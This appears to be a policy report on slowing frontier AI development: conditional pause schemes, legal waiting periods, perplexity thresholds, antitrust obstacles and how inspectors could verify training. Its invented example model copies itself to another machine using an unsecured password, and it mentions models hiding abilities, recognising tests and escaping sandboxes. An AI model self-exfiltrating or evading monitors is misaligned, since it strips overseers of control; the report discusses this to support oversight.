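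Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches, which is very critical of Anthropic, points out that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. Still, a developer that can lose several weeks and remain near the front does not get a payoff of 0, so the fear of losing everything by slowing alone looks exaggerated for short delays.

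### Does another careful developer make the race safer?

Some critics think a careful developer does more harm by speeding up the race than good by being careful. thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so leads other companies to do both. He also thinks Anthropic's "top" is badly inadequate, which would make this a poor trade even if every rival copied it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that people who favour a race may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that by racing they make their opponents more likely to race too.

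A careful company could make things worse by joining the race to build a dangerously powerful system. Suppose that without it, whoever builds the system first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the careful company, if it joins, has a one-in-three chance of getting there first and would run a risk of only 10%.

| Effect on rivals | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
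| They carry on as before | 20% | About 17% |
| They copy its safety practices | 15% | About 13% |
| They cut corners to keep up | 25% | 20% |
| They cut more corners | 30% | About 23% |

If competition raises the rivals' risk above 25%, the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely, even though it is much safer than any of them. This would not be visible in its own safety record, because what matters most is how it changes the behaviour of the companies more likely to develop the technology first.

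The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's decision to accept embedded evaluators suggests that Anthropic can raise its rivals' standards. But ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that following US companies has saved Chinese developers about seven months. US developers therefore help the competitors they say they must stay ahead of by advancing the frontier. Anthropic is responsible for only part of this, since Chinese developers could also follow OpenAI and Google.

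A defender of Anthropic can reply that closing the company now would not undo how much it has already sped up AI development. Many of its researchers would probably join competitors, which could also use the computing power it no longer needed. The remaining companies might slow down very little, and Anthropic would lose its influence over them. Because US developers are so close in capability, this is a convincing reason not to shut down alone.

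This argument is a weaker defence of Anthropic's decision to enter the race, when there were fewer strong competitors. Almost any large AI company could also use it as an excuse, since each can say that its staff and chips would go to someone worse.

The reply also doesn't show that Anthropic has to lead. thezvi notes that a company can race to the top from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. A developer could let others release more capable agents first, keep its own agents capable enough to attract customers and researchers, and put more effort into safety. This would put less pressure on rivals to speed up, but the developer would probably earn less.

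Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that it may have some room to slow down without losing its influence. By Amodei's account, the company gave up much of a several-month lead, but OpenAI still matched its commitment on evaluators in September. One case can't show how far a company can fall behind before its rivals stop copying it.

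## What do the proposals for a conditional pause require?

Anthropic asked in June 2026 for the option of a pause and said that developers would need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). Without an agreed trigger, any company can claim that it isn't time to pause yet. A pause with no condition for ending it can outlast its purpose, and without an overseer, each company decides for itself whether the conditions have been met.

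The proposals range from a scheme in which developers stop only when a model fails a test to a worldwide halt until superintelligence can be shown to be safe. Most address one or two of Anthropic's questions much better than they address the others.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposes one of the most complete schemes, though it predates agents that can work for days. The scheme has five steps, which are easiest to follow with an invented model.

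Suppose a developer called Northgate has trained a coding model, Heron, to sell to businesses like the online shop. Northgate first tests Heron for dangerous abilities. One test places Heron in a sealed environment that contains an unsecured password. In 3 of 50 runs, Heron uses the password to copy itself to another machine, which exceeds the agreed limit of zero.

Northgate then stops training Heron and withdraws it from everyone except the team studying the problem. It also tells its rivals what Heron did. One rival is training agents in a similar way, so it pauses that training run. Another, which makes models that generate video, continues its work because only related work has to stop.

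Researchers then look for the cause and find that some training tasks had rewarded Heron for getting hold of extra computers. Northgate removes those tasks, retrains the model and runs 300 new tests. Heron passes them all, so its true failure rate is probably below 1%. If that meets the standard for resuming, Northgate and its rival restart the paused work.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, Northgate pauses because of public pressure, and its rivals decide for themselves whether to follow. Alternatively, the developers could sign an agreement in advance, so that a rival that kept training would break a contract. They could also all hire the same auditor, who would test every company's models and tell the others when one failed. Finally, the law could require the tests and the pause, and a regulator could enforce both.

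Something like a voluntary conditional pause happened in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records, although no rule required it to. It found break-ins and paused some of its cyber tests.

The looser versions also penalise developers for testing more. If Heron copies itself in 6% of runs, the chance that it never does so is about 5% over 50 runs but 73% over five. Northgate could have avoided the pause by testing less. A shared auditor or a regulator could prevent this by setting the number of runs.

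Frequent failures would be harder to deal with. Suppose five developers do closely related work, and each has a 10% chance of failing a test in any month. At least one would fail in about 41% of months, and all five would have to stop. The developers might spend much of the year paused, or there would be strong pressure to make the tests easier. Agreeing to stop together could also break competition law, unless a government requires or permits it.

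### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September 2026 plan has no single trigger, because he wants to slow development continuously. Amodei proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
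2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

The evaluators could find out whether a developer had kept a promise to slow down. But they would have no power to stop a training run, and the first essay doesn't specify a pace of development they could hold the developer to.

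In June, Amodei wrote that the policies many safety advocates had focused on, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were "not enough". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his alternative, in which qualified third parties would have to test models and a government agency could block or withdraw the dangerous ones. He compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly.

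His November essay outlines a law with five principles. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI explains that it would apply only to frontier developers:

- They would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
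- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly AI could improve itself.
- Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match.

Covering training and internal use in a law matters a lot for agents. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied to it.

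thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that xAI or Meta couldn't game it. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The power to block a model is harder to satisfy with paperwork, provided the regulator does its own testing.

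Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with the law. To protect the US lead, he also proposes tighter limits on China's access to chips and to data centres abroad, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

### The legal waiting period

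The waiting period is the most specific part of Amodei's plan. A developer that finished a much more capable model could not use it to advance the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In terms of Anthropic's three questions, completing the model triggers the wait, the wait ends on a fixed date unless extended, and the agency decides.

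Even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei compares the delay to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

Staff would keep using the previous model during the wait, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new model is at research. A 75-day wait loses about 12 or 13 days of progress if the new model would have made their research 20% faster, and about 37 days if it would have doubled their speed.

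The rule would have the most effect if AI took over the research completely. Suppose one model could build a better successor in 60 days, that successor could build the next in 30, and the time kept halving. In theory, any number of generations would fit into 120 days. If every new model had to wait 75 days before it could begin, there could be only about five generations a year, however fast the models worked, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

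The 90-day wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the policies would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement and wouldn't stop progress from accelerating dramatically from today's pace, according to Common Dreams. The wait also gives people time to study a model but doesn't require them to understand it. A regulator would need the plan's other powers to stop a model that people still didn't understand after 90 days.

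Developers might also get around the definition of "much more capable" by releasing small updates. Ten updates, each 5% better than the last, would make the model 63% better, though no single update would be a large advance. The law could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed the wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule is stricter on this point because it covers any new model that advances the frontier.

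The safety exception is similarly hard to apply, because some work may improve both safety and capabilities. Using a new model to find training tasks that reward cheating is clearly safety work, but removing those tasks may also make the next agent better at its job. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's voluntary rule lets the company decide what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work. Under a legally required wait, someone outside the company would have to decide.

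### Blocking models above a threshold

Under Amodei's fifth principle, a regulator could hold back a model for much longer than 90 days. The pause would start when a model crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and end when safety caught up. A qualified agency such as CAISSI, the US government's AI testing body, would provide the thresholds. Amodei doesn't suggest any figures.

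UA.News reports that he prefers this to a cap on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. A cap is easier to inspect, but unlike a capability threshold, it gets looser as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips.

A regulator that wants to block the *training* of a model above some level of ability has to know how able the model will be before anyone has trained it. Because the regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, it would have to rely on forecasts, or order the developer to stop partway through training and test what it had so far.

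### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's preferred measure would make such forecasts easier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen before. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki reports the logarithm of this number, or log-perplexity:

**L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n**

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 10 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect score is 1.

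Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published figures mean roughly the following:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

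Small numerical differences can accompany large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, while the model at 0.76 produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking mathematics. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Pachocki wants to use perplexity because, unlike most tests, it doesn't quickly go out of date. It also tracks progress whether people or AI systems are doing the research, and developers can forecast it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final score on the company's internal code by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A regulator could therefore ask for the expected score before a large training run began.

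A limit on perplexity would also be harder to evade with better algorithms than a cap on computing power would be. A METR staff member quoted by thezvi, who posts as Tenobrus, prefers a perplexity limit for roughly this reason, though he isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right metric for pacing.

The measure misses what models learn after pretraining, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that skills in cybersecurity and mathematics would emerge where they did. Any limit the industry chose would therefore be partly a guess about what models could do above it.

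Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, though it must be above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only about an eighth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger increases in intelligence, so later limits might need to be closer together.

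Comparing companies' scores is difficult but perhaps possible. Microsoft's AI division tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). Yet Microsoft's AI chief says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, but that objection matters less here because a model can be dangerous without being accurate about everything.

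A bigger worry is that a developer close to a binding limit would want its model to score worse, even though companies normally want their models to score well. OpenAI takes its measurements on its own internal code, so a rival could leave similar code out of its training data to make its model look less capable than it was. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this effect when he says that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. An auditor would therefore need several secret datasets covering different subjects.

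### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman want a series of thresholds that developers could pass only with good enough safeguards, and also a limit on how far AI can surpass people. The limit goes further than Amodei's fifth principle, under which a developer whose safety work kept up could continue indefinitely. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Suppose the owner of the online shop hands the business to a superintelligent agent that serves her interests. If she can't follow any of its decisions, she isn't running the shop any more, even if profits rise. Altman expressed this concern by saying "I don't want to be a Labrador", Business Today reported. The limit could rise if people became more capable themselves.

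According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress at first. He expects the question of how much smarter than people AI should be to come later. OpenAI's choice of monitorability for the first threshold makes sense, since weak monitoring makes the other evidence about alignment less reliable.

Pachocki gives a more urgent reason. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. As models approach 0.70, he also expects them to recognise more often when they are being tested, and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read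 a model's written reasoning.

These proposals only partly answer Anthropic's three questions. They include a measure for the trigger but no number. Pachocki says what he expects in the 0.68–0.70 window, but doesn't propose it as the limit. The proposals indicate what kind of achievement would allow work to continue, but don't define success. They also don't specify who would decide, which is a serious gap because OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will need some judgement. OpenAI gives no timetable, describes no role for government, and doesn't say what would happen to a company that crossed the limit early.

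These gaps may be reasonable in a first proposal, since a number that OpenAI chose alone might favor its own interests. But if Pachocki is right about 2027, the industry has very little time to agree on one.

### The case for a halt until safety is shown

MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI think the trigger for a pause has already occurred. They think development should stop now and restart only when someone has shown that it is safe.

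MIRI argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue what people intend, and that a mistake could be impossible to correct. Investigators can study a plane crash and fix the design, but nobody could fix a superintelligence that had taken control, so developers would have to succeed the first time. A regulator might also miss the last safe moment to stop, because progress is too fast or because models are too good at hiding their abilities.

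In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's researchers propose a coalition led by the US and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. Members would track AI chips to check compliance. People could keep using safe existing AI applications. The halt would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe.

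MIRI's proposed agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs. If they halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in a little over three years. Such research is much harder to police than large data centres.

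PauseAI wants a treaty and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Large training runs would need the agency's approval, and it would allow general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. This proposal clearly answers all three questions. But if "guarantee" means certainty, the halt would be permanent, because no developer could ever be certain that a system is safe.

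Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The condition for ending the pause is therefore political. Congress could end it by passing weak rules before AI became any safer, or leave it in force for years by failing to agree.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to Amodei's case-by-case approach because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict a model's dangers. They warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong if the threshold concerns superintelligence, but weaker for today's models, because testers found before OpenAI released Astra that it could attack hardened software.

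Supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing disagree most about what more capable models would teach us. Amodei thinks that researchers learn how to make AI safe by studying the models they have and carefully building better ones. If he's right, a complete halt would stop them from testing their methods on stronger systems. MIRI thinks that methods that work on a weaker system may fail once a system can outwit the people checking it, so success at each step could create false confidence. Researchers could still do years of safety work on existing models during a halt, so it would hold back their research less than Amodei's argument suggests.

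Enforcement is probably the halt's biggest practical weakness. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared a global pause to nuclear arms control but thought it would be even harder, because training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A secret programme would also gain more from a long halt than from a short one, because everyone else would be paused for longer.

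### The case against any limit

According to InfoCom, Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. This argument is strongest against a long halt that binds only US companies. It is weaker against a 90-day wait, because a lead of six to twelve months could survive one such wait. The lead might not survive repeated waits if each one shortened it further.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the largest companies would end up writing the rules, because they can afford "armies of lawyers".

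Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, so Argil would face no new duties unless it reached the frontier. A newcomer that reached the frontier would take on all the duties at once, which would favor the companies already there. The complaint about officials is harder to answer, because a government that can block training could use that power to punish a company it disliked or to keep the best models for itself. Published criteria, time limits on each order and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, and Amodei's outline would be stronger with them. Leaving everything to the companies has the same weakness, since a chief executive would then control whether training stops and the public would have no appeal.

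In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues share these doubts but would still prepare for a slowdown. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments carry it out badly. They would first set a threshold for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer passed it, the government would give the developer incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

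Before any pause, the proposals call for giving the government a clearer view of how far companies have automated their research and for developing ways to verify an agreement. These steps would cost little compared with a halt and would be useful even if nobody slowed down. But incentives may not be enough if the first company to automate research stands to gain hundreds of billions of dollars.

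### What would happen to the agent roadmaps?

None of the main proposals would necessarily require the online shop to stop using the agent. They differ much more in how they would affect OpenAI's automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, and Anthropic's steady handover of research to Claude.

| Proposal | Effect on the research roadmaps |
|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | On schedule until a model fails a test, then delayed until the problem is fixed |
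| Amodei's waiting period | Delayed by weeks or months |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Delayed for as long as safety lags behind, if the threshold is low enough |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | On schedule until models reach a limit that nobody has set |
| Fist and Khan's incentives | Slowed once automated research passes a risk threshold |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Stopped until federal rules exist; superintelligence banned permanently |
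| MIRI and PauseAI | Ended, unless safety can be shown |
| No new limits | On schedule, apart from pauses that companies choose |

Suppose OpenAI finished four much more capable models before March 2028 and observed a 75-day waiting period after each. If each model made research 20% faster than the last, the waits would delay the automated researcher by about 50 days in total, perhaps to late April or May. If each one doubled the speed of research, the delay would be about 150 days, pushing its arrival to August. OpenAI could still sell each new model during the wait, because the rule would restrict only its use in building successors.

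OpenAI's proposed limits could delay its roadmap substantially or not at all, depending on where the first limit is set. A first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70 would stop OpenAI just before the range where Pachocki expects the next major abilities, and the company would have to solve monitoring before pretraining a stronger model. If the first limit were 0.60, OpenAI might finish the automated researcher without reaching it. Even the 0.70 limit might not stop the project, because OpenAI could keep improving a model at that level through reinforcement learning.

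## Could rivals lawfully agree to slow down and check on each other?

Many proposals for a conditional pause require competing developers to stop together. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. A lawful agreement would also achieve little if a company could break it undetected, and developers have only recently begun to let outsiders inspect them.

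### What US competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply it by weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, a test known as the rule of reason. But some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means courts don't consider whether the companies had a good reason for making them.

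Agreements to limit output usually belong to that group. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause might belong to it too, because in form direct competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants the law to leave room for cooperation on safety, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacle.

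Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry. AI developers who say that competition makes them build too fast would be making a very similar argument.

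Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. The second difference is smaller than it seems, since a badly built bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, while a pause could apply only to models that had failed a safety test. Courts also have little experience with AI pauses, and Felstead notes in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that they sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule to unfamiliar types of arrangement.

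### A voluntary pause, a shared auditor or a contract

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Northgate, the invented developer whose coding model copied itself to another machine, could decide alone to stop training that model. A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, and Northgate would not have made one. If public pressure led each of its rivals to decide separately to stop too, they would still be fairly safe.

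If Northgate and its rivals instead signed a contract to stop whenever one of them failed a test, a court could treat the contract as a plain limit on output. Using a shared auditor falls in between, because each company would sign only with the auditor. But a rival would still have to stop when Northgate's model failed, so one company's test result would restrict another's products. The companies could lower the risk by agreeing to stop only when their own models failed, though a rival training a very similar model could then continue.

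| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Rivals may not stop |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a joint contract | One company's failure still restricts the others |
| A contract between the companies | High | A court may find it illegal *per se* |
| A legal duty to stop | Little or none for obeying it | Congress has to pass it |

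To make a pause hold, companies would need to write down who must stop and when, tell each other about failed tests, check that everyone had complied, and penalise anyone who hadn't. As Felstead points out, these measures would also establish the agreement and its terms. A plaintiff who had to prove that an agreement existed could show the court the companies' documents.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it has the same problem. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal could break section 1.

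European law might not be more permissive. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls the European Union's case against a group of carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those companies were keeping a safer technology off the road, which is nearly the opposite of the purpose of a pause. But the case shows that an agreement about technical development can count as a cartel even if nobody discusses prices.

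### The lawsuit over Amodei's essay

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. (SpaceXAI is the newer name for Musk's xAI.) The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from the companies' employees. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

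Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a deal. US courts have held that companies don't break section 1 merely by watching each other and behaving alike, and these companies didn't behave alike, since Google released four models that autumn while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding some back. Private contacts might give the plaintiffs better evidence. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The case would then depend on whether they discussed how to stop agents escaping or how quickly to train the next model.

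A weak case can still deter a company. A winning plaintiff can collect three times the damage. If a court found that an illegal six-week pause had made Anthropic's products worth 5% less during those weeks, the damage at October's rate of revenue would be about $470 million, or $1.4 billion after tripling. Anthropic could pay that, but its lawyers would probably worry more about years of litigation, further class actions and suits by state governments over an agreement the company didn't have to make. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the US law firm Holland & Knight, adds that directors have duties to shareholders, which matters more now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares.

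### Would a waiver solve it?

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson replied a few days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, but he said he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

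Others thought Amodei didn't need a waiver. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Lehane saw no need for one to talk about safety, and that Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before starting work. Several competition lawyers pointed out that the authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. These views conflict with Amodei's less than they seem to. OpenAI can probably warn Google about a flaw that lets agents out of a sandbox without any special permission. But pacing requires both companies to agree to train their next models more slowly, which is much riskier legally.

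Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had widened their request, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging", means making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that bound everyone would suit the companies already in front. It would be less convincing against an exemption limited to models that had failed an independent test.

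The Justice Department, which shares enforcement with the FTC, had sounded a little more open. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he would consider "creative solutions" while continuing to crack down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). But federal officials can only promise not to bring their own cases, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

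The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and bodies that write technical standards some protection under antitrust law, so developers could probably write a shared test for dangerous abilities. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down together. Joint investment would be legally safer, but it would not assure any company that its rivals were slowing down.

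Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. A company that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its rivals, even if they all stop on the same day. Amodei's proposed law would work this way, as would the version of coordinated pausing in which a regulator orders the halt. US law also generally lets companies lobby together for such a rule. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

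### What would an inspector have to detect?

Whether a contract or a law requires a pause, someone has to check that developers are following it. How hard that is depends on which activities the pause covers.

| Activity | Signs from outside | Evidence inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Chip purchases, large data centres, heavy use of power | Training logs and saved copies of the model |
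| RL | Similar, but easily confused with serving customers | Records of which attempts changed the model |
| Agents doing AI research | Almost none | Agents' work logs, access records and interviews with staff |

Pretraining at the frontier is hard to hide because of its size. An Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used for training, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for about a month. The chips, servers and cooling would draw around 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a data centre that large, and its electricity company would know about it. But a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, would need only 1,000 chips for the same length of time and could fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

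These signs show what a company could do, but not whether it is doing it. If Anthropic delayed pretraining and used the chips to serve customers instead, the building would look the same from above and might use about as much electricity. So an inspector needs evidence from the chips themselves.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way rivals could check on each other's training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and an inspector could later check whether the saved copies matched them. The inspector could examine a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only for chips the inspector knows about, so Shavit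 would also track chips from the factory onwards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways governments could eventually check compliance with an agreement. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a company would have to defeat all six at once. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat, so a pause that began in 2027 would have to depend mostly on people.

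RL is harder to recognise than pretraining. Much of the computing time in RL is spent on the model's attempts at tasks, and a chip does nearly the same work when an agent attempts a task for a customer. The difference is that in RL the developer later uses some of the results to change the model. An inspector who saw only the attempts couldn't tell whether the company was training an agent or running one for customers.

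Internal research is even harder to check, because the model doesn't change. An agent that speeds up Anthropic's training code and the agent that fixes the online shop's payment page could run on the same chips and write similar-looking programs. To enforce Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, an inspector would have to know who gave the agent its task and why, and decide whether the task counted as safety work.

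Some of the records an inspector would need already exist. Anthropic used its internal task records to measure how much of its research Claude was doing, and an inspector could search the same kind of record for capability research that used a model still in its waiting period. The company could leave tasks out of the records, so the inspector would also need to see the systems that produce them and question staff in private.

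The checks could create a separate legal problem, because competitors can also break competition law by sharing sensitive information. An independent inspector could review each company's training schedule and tell the others only whether it had kept its promise, so rivals wouldn't need to see each other's schedules.

### Who has been let in?

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to such an inspector in 2026. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

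| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Anthropic: Faculty | Model tests, simulated attacks and alignment | At an early stage |
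| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

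METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of these. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly question each removal. A training run's start date doesn't obviously fall into any of those categories. So if Anthropic began pretraining its next model before January, METR might be able to tell the public, provided it could see the run.

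The architecture is a gap, however. If Anthropic adopted a design in which the model wrote down less of its reasoning, the model would be harder to monitor, and METR would have to notice the change from the model's behaviour.

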